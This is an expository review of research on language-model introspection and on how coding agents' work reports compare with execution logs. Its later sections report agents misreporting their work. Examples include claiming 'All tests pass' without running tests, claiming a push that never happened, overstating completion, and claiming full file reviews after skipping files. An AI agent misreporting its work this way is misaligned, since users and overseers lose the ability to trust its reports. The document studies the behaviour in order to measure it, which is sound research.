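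In one version of Ferrara's test, the model finished its task before answering questions about whether its computation had changed. This condition is the closest to a work report, and the models did no better in it. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer every time but reported less confidence in it after an alteration, so some information about the alteration had affected its stated confidence.

Ferrara's results don't necessarily contradict Lindsey's. Ferrara's models were much smaller, and many of the changes did not stand for any concept. Ferrara also told the models to reply only in a structured data format, which may have mattered because Macar and colleagues found that demanding a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B, though not in a larger model. A user who asks an agent for a work report in a fixed format might run into the same problem.

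Larger models can also hold relevant information that they don't express in their output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between goals such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then began its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, which did not happen when they began with the option it preferred. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases.

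### Is detecting an anomaly introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, whose control tests appeared in the previous section, suspect that models notice only that something is odd. Such a model might not distinguish a change in its activations from strange text in its input, in which case its reports would not be specifically about itself.

Two experiments suggest that strange text alone isn't enough to make models respond as they do to an injection. Lederman and Mahowald changed the models' acknowledgement of the instructions from "Ok" to an out-of-place word like "Bread". Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one. Zou and colleagues wrote the concept words openly into the list instead of injecting them, and models rarely picked out their positions. Both tests used words that were only mildly strange, so they don't rule out confusion in other cases.

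If the models do detect anomalies in their own activations, Zou and colleagues argue that this can count as introspection, provided the change causes the report by an internal route and doesn't simply push the model into saying the answer. Under the less demanding definition used here, a model's report is both faithful and grounded if an injection causes the model to say correctly that something has changed.

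The answer is less clear under the stricter definition from Song, Lederman and colleagues, because Rubin and colleagues' external probe was more accurate than the model and used less computation. One could reply that the probe had an advantage because it had learned from trials labeled with the answers. For someone deciding whether to trust a report, what the model can detect matters more than what we call that ability, since a model could detect one of its states and still be unable to report on others.

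### From disturbances to ordinary work

An anomaly detector might help an agent report that something had gone wrong inside it, but it would not help the agent describe work that went smoothly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by parallel paths, it was doing the sum in its usual way, so even a perfect detector would have found nothing wrong. To report accurately how it had reached 95, the model would have needed some other source of information.

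Gurnee and colleagues provide more direct evidence about ordinary writing. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" in the J-space with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, still wrote good Spanish. Its report depended on the pattern and its writing did not, so the report could be wrong even when the writing was good.

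In another test, the model continued a passage in which every line was about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and changing any counts there made no difference. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there, and the model correctly answered 46. The model had used information about line length while writing fluently, but that information was not in a reportable form until the researchers asked for it.

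This looks a little like automaticity in people, and it gives some reason to expect gaps in a model's reports of fluent work. It also shows that the model can report at least some of the missing information when asked. But the timing of the request may matter. In a related test, the researchers asked the model to name a passage's tense or the next word's part of speech before it read the passage. The answer then appeared in the J-space as the model read, but not when they had only asked it to predict the next word.

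People usually question an agent after it has finished. A question at the end can't change the activations behind the earlier text, so the agent can only use what those activations already contain. Beilock and Carr's experienced golfers gave longer descriptions of a putt when they knew beforehand that they would have to describe it. An agent might likewise report better on its work if people told it at the start what it would have to explain.

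## Whether a model has self-monitoring that absorbed work could suspend

Step 3 of the argument from flow requires a model to have self-monitoring that stops, or at least weakens, when the work runs smoothly. A model that never monitors its work might also describe its fluent work badly, but for a different reason. In people, the usual explanation for weakened self-monitoring is that the task takes attention away from the self. Language models also have a mechanism called attention, but it works differently.

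### Attention in people and in transformers

Harder tasks reduce self-reflection only up to a point. *The Neuroscience of the Flow State* (van der Linden, Tops and Bakker, 2021) links flow to the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that releases norepinephrine. When the background level is low, people are bored and respond weakly to everything. At a medium level, they respond strongly to what matters for the task. At a high level, they respond to almost anything and are easily distracted. If someone's efforts stop working, worry and self-reflection return. Nobody had tested the link with flow directly when the review appeared, but it fits the brain scans that Ulrich and colleagues took while people did easy, well-matched and overly hard sums.

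Most language models are transformers. In a transformer, attention is a calculation that lets the processing of one token draw on results from earlier tokens. In each layer, every attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query *q*ₜ with the key *k*ᵢ of every token so far, and the closeness of the match sets how much of each value *v*ᵢ it takes in:

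outputₜ = Σᵢ *w*ₜᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *w*ₜᵢ = exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query, and the sums run over all tokens up to the current one. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) explains that the computation for a new token grows with the length of the text. But a standard transformer runs the same layers whether the next word is obvious or depends on a difficult calculation, so the difficulty of a word doesn't change how much computation is left for self-monitoring.

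Tasks can still interfere with each other. The weights *w* in one head add up to 1, so a head that takes more from one token takes less from the others, and a token's activations can hold only a limited amount of information. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how far models could count while also doing a second task. Claude Sonnet 5's limit fell by 28% with one kind of second task and 29% with another. With a third kind, which involved grids, the model counted as well as before but got only 66 to 79% of the grid answers right. Making the prompt equally long without adding a task had no effect.

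Even a small instruction can make a model worse at its main task. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models that had to follow a formatting instruction did 6 to 10% worse on a general knowledge test. The reasoning model o4-mini solved 93% of single maths problems without such an instruction, but only 27% when it had three problems in a row and an instruction to follow. Part of that fall may come from the extra problems. The researchers suggest that o4-mini used too much of its reasoning on the format and too little on the maths.

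If following a formatting rule can make a model worse at arithmetic, doing arithmetic might make it worse at monitoring itself. The architecture therefore doesn't rule out step 3, but it gives no reason to expect the human pattern, in which self-related thought returns under overload. Both experiments scored the models' work, not their reports on it.

### What remains of earlier work

A golfer's memory of a putt can fade or change. A model's record of its earlier processing does neither, as long as the software keeps it. The software stores the keys and values of every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that adding a word *w* to a text *s* leaves the result *h*ᵢ for every earlier position *i* unchanged, at every layer:

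*h*ᵢ(*s* + *w*) = *h*ᵢ(*s*)

If step 2 of the argument, that performers recall poorly what they did not monitor, applies to a model, the reason therefore can't be ordinary forgetting. But a model can't always use a result it has stored. Each layer reads only the keys and values that the same layer computed for earlier tokens. If a result first appears in a late layer, the early layers can't use it when they process later tokens, unless the model has written it out.

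The store is also large. In a standard design it takes 2*NLDρ* bytes, where *N* is the number of layers, *L* the number of tokens, *D* the number of values in each layer's keys for one token, and *ρ* the bytes per number. For a model with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers and 2 bytes each, a thousand tokens take up about half a gigabyte. Software can't keep this for every conversation for ever, so what the model can draw on later depends on what happens after the work:

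| After the work | Earlier text | Keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks a question in the same session | All of it | All of them |
| A new session starts with the full transcript | All of it | The same model can rebuild them |
| The model summarises its context | The summary | Only those computed from the summary |
| A new session starts with no transcript | None | None |

The model can rebuild the store in a new session because the same weights turn the same text into the same results, apart from small rounding differences. It needs every token of the original text to do this, including any reasoning trace. If a summary leaves out a failed attempt, the model can't rebuild the activations for that attempt.

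None of these losses depends on whether the work was fluent. If anything, hesitant work is at greater risk, contrary to the argument from flow, because a model that backtracks and checks writes more text and fills its context window sooner.

### Whether a model can use what it keeps

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can report an earlier state. They used a version of concept injection, adding a concept to the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B while it processed the opening of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with or without the injection, so the only evidence was in what the model had stored from the opening.

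With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how earlier states can reach later processing and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper on introspection. With the document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. If the document had just made the model more willing to say yes to anything, the probability without an injection should have risen much more.

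The information was inside the model even when it answered no. The researchers converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. After an injection, the signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48 of 64, came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. With suitable prompts, the researchers could also tell from the activations which of nine concepts they had injected. This worked 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

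Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, ranged from about chance to 84% depending on the prompt. The best prompt had a passage of meaningless filler followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Injection also changed the answers to some unrelated questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not claim that the model monitors itself. The concept may simply have persisted in the store, where later processing could pick it up.

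How models judge their own answers provides better evidence of monitoring. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence in answers to trivia questions when asked for it or beforehand. They replaced the activations at the line break straight after an answer, where the model had not yet processed the request for a confidence rating, with activations from a question on which its confidence was low. Its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Activations from a high-confidence question raised it.

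So the model seems to assess an answer as it finishes it, store the assessment and retrieve it on request. The assessment contained more than the probabilities of the words in the answer, so it didn't just measure how fluently the model had produced them. This is close to self-monitoring as defined earlier, and it happens without anyone asking for it. However, the answers were only a few words long, and Kumaran and colleagues pasted them back into the prompt, so the same process might assess an answer that someone else wrote. They also didn't test whether it continues when the model has a lot else to do.

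### Suspended, absent or unused

A poor self-report could mean that monitoring is *suspended* during demanding work, that it is *absent* altogether, or that it takes place but goes *unused* when the model writes its report. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

| Monitoring is | When the task load rises | When someone asks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | The monitoring signal in the activations weakens, and reports get worse | A better question helps little, because the model recorded little at the time |
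| Absent | There is no signal at any load | The model can only reason from the text, as an outsider could |
| Unused | The signal stays readable | Reports are poor by default but improve with a better question or with training |

If absorbed work suspends self-monitoring simply because the two compete, the model's reports on its work should get steadily worse as the load rises. If the model instead resembles a person in flow, its reports should be worst when the task is just manageable and improve when it becomes too hard. Worse reports under load are not enough to show that monitoring was suspended, since harder work is also harder for an outsider to describe.

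Most of the direct evidence fits *unused*. Ferrara's models could not tell whether someone had altered their computation. After Ferrara trained a version of one of them to report such alterations, it correctly identified all 100 unaltered runs and all 100 altered ones, with alterations it had not seen in training. In the untrained models, probes could read the alteration without error from activations in layers close to the output. However, training might have built a new route from the activations to the answer, so *unused* may overstate how available the information was before training.

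*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for a state its researchers call pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could read it from the activations where the answer formed. They could also train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, however they asked, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. This held even when they asked while the state was present, so forgetting can't explain it.

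Researchers had put these states into the models, and a model that can't report one may still keep track of its ordinary work. The confidence results also suggest that models have some monitoring. None of this work supports the idea that absorbed work suspends monitoring, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because the researchers didn't vary how demanding the task was. Ferrara planned to test whether reports get worse with delay, but the published experiments varied the text the model could see, not the delay.

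### An experiment that varies the load

There appears to be no published experiment that varies a model's task load and measures how accurate its self-reports are. The counting and formatting studies supply half of one. The rest could go as follows:

1. A model answers several hundred questions with no extra task, a light one or a heavy one. The researchers choose the questions so that it gets about 70% right in each condition and writes about the same amount.
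2. Afterwards, it says which answers are probably wrong and which ones it checked. The researchers compare this with the correct answers and the execution log.
3. A different model of similar ability reads the same transcript and answers the same questions about it.
4. The researchers repeat the experiment with the questions about the work announced in advance, and with questions asked partway through.

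The important quantity is the model's advantage over the outsider at each load *ℓ*:

*G*(*ℓ*) = accuracy of the model's reports − accuracy of the outsider's reports

If the load suspends monitoring, *G* should be positive at a light load and shrink towards zero as the load gets heavier. If there is no monitoring, *G* should stay near zero. If monitoring goes unused, *G* should be near zero with an ordinary question but rise with a better question, even at a heavy load. A probe that reads the model's confidence from its activations during the work would help distinguish these cases.

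The outsider can't be a fresh copy of the model with the same transcript in the same format, because the copy would rebuild the same keys and values and so have everything the original had. Researchers would also need to compare smooth and hesitant work at the same load, since a heavy load isn't quite the same as fluency.

### A skill that a model has but can't describe

The closest parallel to automaticity comes from models that learn to make choices before they can say how they make them. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) used it to study what changes inside the model.

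They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had a random preference *p*ᵢ, between −100 and 100, for each of five attributes. The value of an option *x* was

*U*(*x*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values that attribute *i* can take. Suppose Samsa's preference is −100 for noise and −50 for price. One machine is quieter than another by 30% of the possible range but dearer by 40%. The quieter one gains 30 points for noise and loses 20 for price, so the model should choose it.

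In training, the model saw only pairs of options and the right choice, never the preferences behind them. The researchers then worked out from its choices how much weight it gave each attribute, and asked it in a separate conversation to state those weights. It couldn't look back at its earlier choices, and because the preferences were random, it couldn't guess the weights from common sense.

They measured the match with correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. For Qwen3 32B, the results at two points in training were:

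| Training steps | Choices and assigned preferences | Stated weights and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier point in training, the model chose well but described its choices badly, rather like a skilled performer who can't explain the skill. By the later point it described them well, although nobody had trained it to do so. Further training thus made its choices easier to report, whereas practice is supposed to make a skill harder for people to report.

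The early failure also depended on how the model answered. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. Perhaps it imagined some choices and worked out the weights from them, much as the researchers did. This was a single training run, but it suggests that the model could work out what it had learned by reasoning before it could state it directly.

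#### The shift to earlier layers

To find where the model kept the preferences, the researchers went through it one layer at a time, removing what it had learned. In the version with accurate reports, performance changed five or six layers earlier than in the other version. They suspect that the parts of the model that put things into words can only use preferences stored in early enough layers.

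An experiment on a smaller model supports this. Qwen3 14B has 40 layers. When training could change all of them, the model learned to choose well but not to describe its choices. When training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports were much more accurate. Training only later layers did not have this effect, so the improvement didn't come merely from training fewer layers.

#### A test of shared mechanism

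Accurate reports could still come from a separate process that happens to give the right answer. Atkinson and colleagues therefore tested whether the model used the same parts for choosing and for reporting. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. One model in each pair started from the version with accurate reports, and the other started from the version with inaccurate reports. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

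The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, layer 38 was the most important for both choosing and reporting. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 was still the most important for reporting, but layer 49 was the most important for choosing.

They checked this by keeping only the parts of the model that mattered most for one task and testing it on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount of behaviour. This is evidence that their reports were grounded as well as faithful. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the test can't yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded.

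The delay may be peculiar to Qwen. In Gemma 4 31B, either choices and reports improved together or the reports stayed poor. But a Gemma model with accurate reports showed the same reliance on early layers. Where a model stores a preference may therefore matter in more models than the order in which the two abilities appear.

#### Preferences are not memories

The model's instructions were to report how heavily it had weighted each attribute "while making your decision", but it had made no decision in that conversation. It could only report a standing preference that training had built into its weights. This is more like Beilock and Carr's golfers describing a typical putt than describing the one they had just taken.

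A work report is mostly about an episode, whose facts are in the context window, not in the weights, so reports about an episode and reports about general preferences could fail separately. An agent might correctly say that it prefers short functions and still be wrong about whether it shortened one this morning.

Singh and colleagues raise another limit. An outsider who watches enough of a model's choices can estimate the weights behind them, which is how researchers measure those weights. A model that states its weights correctly therefore has an advantage only over someone who can't watch it choose.

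### Ratings of focus and interest

If a model could tell how absorbed it was, its ratings of its own focus and interest should follow some internal state. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested this in eight models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. The researchers built a probe for focus by comparing a model's activations when it was told to be focused with those when it was told to be distracted. They built similar probes for interest, happiness and impulsiveness.

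After each turn, they asked the model to rate, for instance, how focused it felt on a scale from 0 to 9. The question and answer did not stay in the conversation. They compared the rating with the probe's score during the model's previous response and with its score just as the model began to answer the question:

| Link between rating and probe | Focus | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| During the previous response | 0.03 | 0.02 |
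| At the start of the answer | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Each figure is the number of standard deviations the rating rises when the probe's score rises by one standard deviation. The ratings were almost unrelated to the state during the response, which is the state a user would want to know about. Over the ten turns, ratings of interest rose while the probe's scores for interest fell. The same happened with focus, though the probe's scores for it fell mainly between the first two turns.

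Asking changed the probed state a great deal, typically moving the score at the start of the answer about three standard deviations from the score at the start of an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last response had an equally large effect. Sinnett and colleagues worried that measuring flow in people would end it. In a model, a question can't alter the stored results of earlier text, but it can change the model's state before the model answers.

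Asking about the past helped only slightly. When the question was how focused the model had felt "while writing your last response", the link with the earlier state rose from 0.03 to 0.07, and for interest it rose from 0.03 to 0.08. In one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers also shifted the focus pattern in different parts of the conversation. Shifting it everywhere before the question had 29% of the effect of shifting it throughout, but shifting it only in the last response had almost no effect. The model could draw somewhat on its earlier state, but hardly on its state during the last response, which the question was about.

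A model's rating of its own focus was also more closely related to its rating of the user's focus than to its rating of how focused "the assistant" seemed, so the model may have been rating the conversation as a whole rather than itself.

The probes may detect a focused style of writing more than a state of focus, since they come from responses that a model wrote when told to be focused or distracted. The models were also small by current standards, but the ratings did not measure the earlier state any better as model size increased, so size alone may not make them more accurate.

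### What would make a claim of absorption true

Suppose a coding agent ends its work report with "I was completely absorbed in this one." The claim could mean that the agent monitored itself less than usual. To check this, researchers would need to find a monitoring signal, such as stored confidence, and show that it was weaker during this job than during others of similar length and difficulty. A high score on a focus probe wouldn't be enough, because a model could write in a focused way while monitoring itself.

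Even if the claim were true, it could be a lucky guess. Zou and colleagues, following Lindsey, set four conditions for an introspective report. Applied to this claim, they would require that:

- the agent's monitoring really was reduced
- the agent would not have made the claim if its monitoring had been normal
- the agent did not infer the claim from how smoothly its own text reads
- the claim comes from a representation of the reduced monitoring, so that the state doesn't simply make words like "absorbed" more likely

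The last condition could be met even though a process that has stopped can't record that it has stopped, because something else could notice the gap later. People often realise that they were absorbed only when they look at the clock. A model could in principle notice such a gap by comparing the stored results from the current job with those from an earlier one in the same context. Nobody has shown that a model does this, and the focus ratings suggest that current models would do it badly.

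The claim could also mean that the work felt absorbing. Meeting all four conditions would not establish that, because it would not show that the model has experiences.

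## How agents' reports of finished work compare with the record

People who use a coding agent rarely ask about its inner states. They read its work report to find out what it did and whether it worked, and they can check much of this against the execution log. Suppose an agent's first attempt at a repair breaks a login page, so the agent undoes it and tries something else. Its report could then go wrong in three ways:

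- *Forgetting* means that the agent can no longer say what happened to the first attempt, even if someone asks.
- *Omission* means that the report leaves the failed attempt out, whether or not the agent could have described it.
- A *false claim* would be a statement that the first attempt worked.

An agent that has forgotten a failure can't retrieve it, so it will leave the failure out of its report and may write something false in its place. But an agent can also leave out a failure it remembers, and the report alone doesn't show which happened, so someone has to ask the agent. The argument from flow predicts forgetting, because its second step is that performers have poor recall of what they did not monitor.

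### What agents can answer but leave out

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, did ask. They gave agents 37 real faults to repair in open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests that show whether a repair works. Each agent received four instructions in turn: investigate without changing anything, write a fix, run the tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. After each instruction, the researchers measured how much a reader could learn from the agent's reports so far:

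1. A language model went through the full record of the session, including tool calls, results and reasoning traces, and listed facts about the work, such as failed attempts, decisions and risks.
2. It turned a sample of these facts into questions with reference answers.
3. The agent answered the questions in a copy of its session, without using any tools.
4. A model that had not done the work answered the same questions from the agent's reports and the user's instructions, and separately from the full record.
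5. A model acting as judge gave each answer full, half or no credit.

The scores over 4,799 questions were:

| Who answered, and from what | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent itself | 93.6% |
| A reader with the full record | 92.7% |
| A reader with everything the terminal displayed | 73.6% |
| A reader with the agent's reports | 52.0% |

The agents could still answer nearly everything, but their reports left out much of that information. They had the earlier session available when they answered, so the result doesn't show what they could have said after compaction. It also isn't evidence of self-knowledge by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, because an outside reader with the same record did almost as well.

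The gap remained when the work succeeded. Hidden tests confirmed 30 of the 37 repairs. On questions about those 30 repairs at the last stage, the reader scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record, a gap of 34.8 percentage points. The researchers had just asked the agents to assess the remaining risk, which was a good opportunity to mention problems.

Some omissions matter more than others. One agent, working on the web framework Django, discovered that on sites with certain custom user accounts, someone who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. The agent's reports did not mention this, and the omission could hurt someone. Another agent, working on the testing tool pytest, temporarily removed its changes to test the original code, but its command crashed before any tests ran. It restored the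 changes, tried again and reported only the later results, which was arguably good editing.

Xu and colleagues had two models judge whether the answers to 200 of the questions would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 questions that both models considered relevant, the reader scored 55.3% using the reports and 91.4% using the full record. Trivial questions therefore don't fully explain the gap, although no human supervisors took part in this test.

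Two people checked 195 of the facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. They estimated that the reports mentioned 55% and 59% of such facts in too little detail to answer the question, and omitted 42% and 34%. For example, one report said that the agent had tested its fix with a fake version of a database program, but the question asked for the names and purposes of the two scripts involved, which few users would want to know. A score of 52% therefore doesn't mean that the reports left out half of what they should have contained.

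Short reports have to leave things out, but these could have been more informative at the same length. When a model with access to the full record rewrote them at about the same total length, the reader's score rose from 67% to 75% on the selected stages tested. HY4-preview did the work, wrote the questions and did much of the grading, which could have distorted the results. However, a separate set of questions, answers and grades from a DeepSeek model gave a similar gap of 39.8 points.

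### One action in eleven

For ordinary use, the best evidence on omission comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. They studied 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of work that developers did with coding agents in their own projects. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls. The researchers treated the agent's last message as its report, split it into claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. They then calculated

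omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

The average was 0.906, so a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions, or about one in eleven.

This figure is less bad than it sounds, because it mostly reflects how much agents compress their work and is little evidence of whether they choose the right things to mention. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim counted for at most one action, so a report with four claims on 59 actions could cover no more than 7% of them. An agent that opens thirty files to find a fault doesn't need to list all thirty.

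Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability by having a model read only the report and list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, editing or running a program. They compared this list with the log using an F1 score, which is high only if the list contains most of what happened and little that did not. The average was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test is harsher than the one Xu and colleagues used, because it counts every routine search, whereas their questions covered facts that a model had picked out as useful.

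Reports omitted only slightly more, by 1.6 percentage points, when developers later corrected the agent's work by changing or removing its code. An incomplete report is therefore normal and only a weak sign that something went wrong.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

Agents often say what they are going to do before they do it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used this to find out whether a report followed what the agent had planned or what it had done. They turned the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* into sequences of action types, and compared them by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of types that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. They defined two measures:

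divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

repair = [LCS(*R*, *P*) − LCS(*R*, *L*)] / |*R*|

Here |*P*| and |*R*| are the numbers of steps in the plan and the report. Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. Repair is positive if the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops without running the tests, but reports doing all three steps. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1/3. The plan contains all three reported steps and the log contains two of them, so repair is also 1/3.

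Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents had followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when agents had departed furthest from it.

Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, then anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so repair can be positive only when the agent has departed from its plan. A departure doesn't always make repair positive, and the drift may well be real, but the correlation probably overstates it. The measures also compare only types of action, so an agent that edited the wrong file would still count as having followed its plan.

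Of the findings about work reports, this one looks most like the human errors described earlier. Dreyfus thought experts who had to explain themselves fell back on rules they no longer used, and an agent may similarly fall back on a plan it no longer followed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compare their result to Lucy Suchman's argument that people make their actions look planned when they describe them afterwards. Neither explanation requires absorption, though. The agent has already written a tidy account of the work in its plan, and could easily reuse it after any kind of session. The researchers say their data can't show why the drift occurs.

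### A measure that failed its check

To find out how many claims in the reports were unsupported, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model label the claims that simple matching rules could not settle, then checked 99 of its labels by hand. The model labelled 67% of these claims as supported by the log, while the human coder labelled only 36% as supported. The two agreed on 55 of the 99.

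Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With these figures, the two would agree 45.5% of the time by chance, so

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was too low for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich to draw any conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. Their method for identifying planned steps passed a similar check, so this failure doesn't undermine the finding about drift. The same model also helped match claims to actions for the omission measure, but it mostly erred in the agents' favour, which would make the reports look more complete than they were.

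The hand-checked cases are still useful as examples. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run them. Another said it had pushed its changes to a remote server, though its log contained no push command.

### A database repair that repaired nothing

Real edits can also lead to false claims. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a session in which a user's program kept failing because some database tables were missing. It went as follows:

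1. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables when the program started.
2. It reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program try to use them.
3. The user restarted the program and got the same errors.
4. When the user complained, the agent looked at the routine again. The routine split the database instructions into chunks and threw away any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk began with a comment, so the routine never created a table.

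The log would have shown that the agent made the edit it described, but its claim about what the edit achieved was false. The agent never tested whether the tables existed, so it could have made the same mistake even with a perfect memory of every step. In a sense it lacked monitoring, since it had no sign that its repair had failed, but the monitoring it lacked was a check on the program rather than awareness of itself.

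Yang and colleagues call a report unfaithful if it contains a false or unsupported claim about the agent's actions or results. This is broader than the definition of faithfulness used so far, because it includes claims that go beyond the evidence. They sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

| Type of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
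| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", when the agent had sent its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | 14 pending to-do items, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A possible cause of silent audio, presented as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A new fix reported as healthy, when the health check was of an older version |

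Some claims belong to more than one type. The largest subtype, with 110 claims, was overstated completeness, where the agent said everything was finished when an identifiable part was not. In another 56 cases, as in the database session, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result.

Yang and colleagues collected these claims in a way that favours overstated success. Users will complain when a repair doesn't work, but they have little reason to complain when it works better than the agent said. The researchers also started from a category of inaccurate self-reports in an earlier survey, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes the category mainly as premature claims of success. So 69.3% is not the share of overstated success among all agents' false claims.

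Yang and colleagues built an automatic detector for unfaithful reports. They also took a separate random sample of SWE-chat sessions to estimate how common such reports are. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. One author judged the claims against the record and another checked the judgements.

More than a third of reports may contain something a careful reader would correct, but probably only a few seriously mislead anyone. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. The two figures are compatible, though they come from different sessions and use different definitions.

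### Claims to have finished

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build new AI agents or improve existing ones, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the record of their work. They faulted a report only if the record contradicted it, not merely because the finished product failed a hidden test.

| Final reports | Number | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
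| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

If the nine contradicted reports had been spread at random over all 61, the chance that all nine claimed completion would have been less than 2%. However, the numbers are small, and a report that admits failure may also make fewer claims that could be false.

Several of the contradictions concerned the final version of the work. One agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run. The agent may well have been right about an earlier version and assumed that the last changes made no difference.

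At least one false statement made an agent look worse than it was. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two practice tasks had scored zero in every round, but its own record listed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The same report left out four tasks on which its performance had got worse. The understated scores look more like a mistake than an attempt to seem successful.

### Files that the agent never opened

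An experiment can distinguish omissions from false claims more clearly if researchers know exactly what the agent should have covered. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, for example to look for security problems, and to say how they had scoped the review. They tested twelve models. A file counted as covered if even one line found only in that file had entered the agent's context. By this generous standard, agents covered every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs. In the other 774, they reported as follows:

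| What the agent reported | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted that it had not covered everything | 152 | 19.6% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

All the files together would have fitted into each model's context window, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps. Some agents had passed work to helper agents and might not have known what the helpers had read. But GPT models that had to do all the work themselves still misled the reader in nearly every incomplete review.

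The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, while agents that had covered every file missed 32%.

The request to explain the scope of the review came before the work began. Advance notice led Beilock and Carr's experienced golfers to say more, but here it did not ensure an honest account. It may still have helped, but the researchers did not run the same reviews without it, so its effect is unknown. They also developed the tasks partly to bring out this behaviour, so the percentages don't apply to agents' work in general.

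### What developers object to

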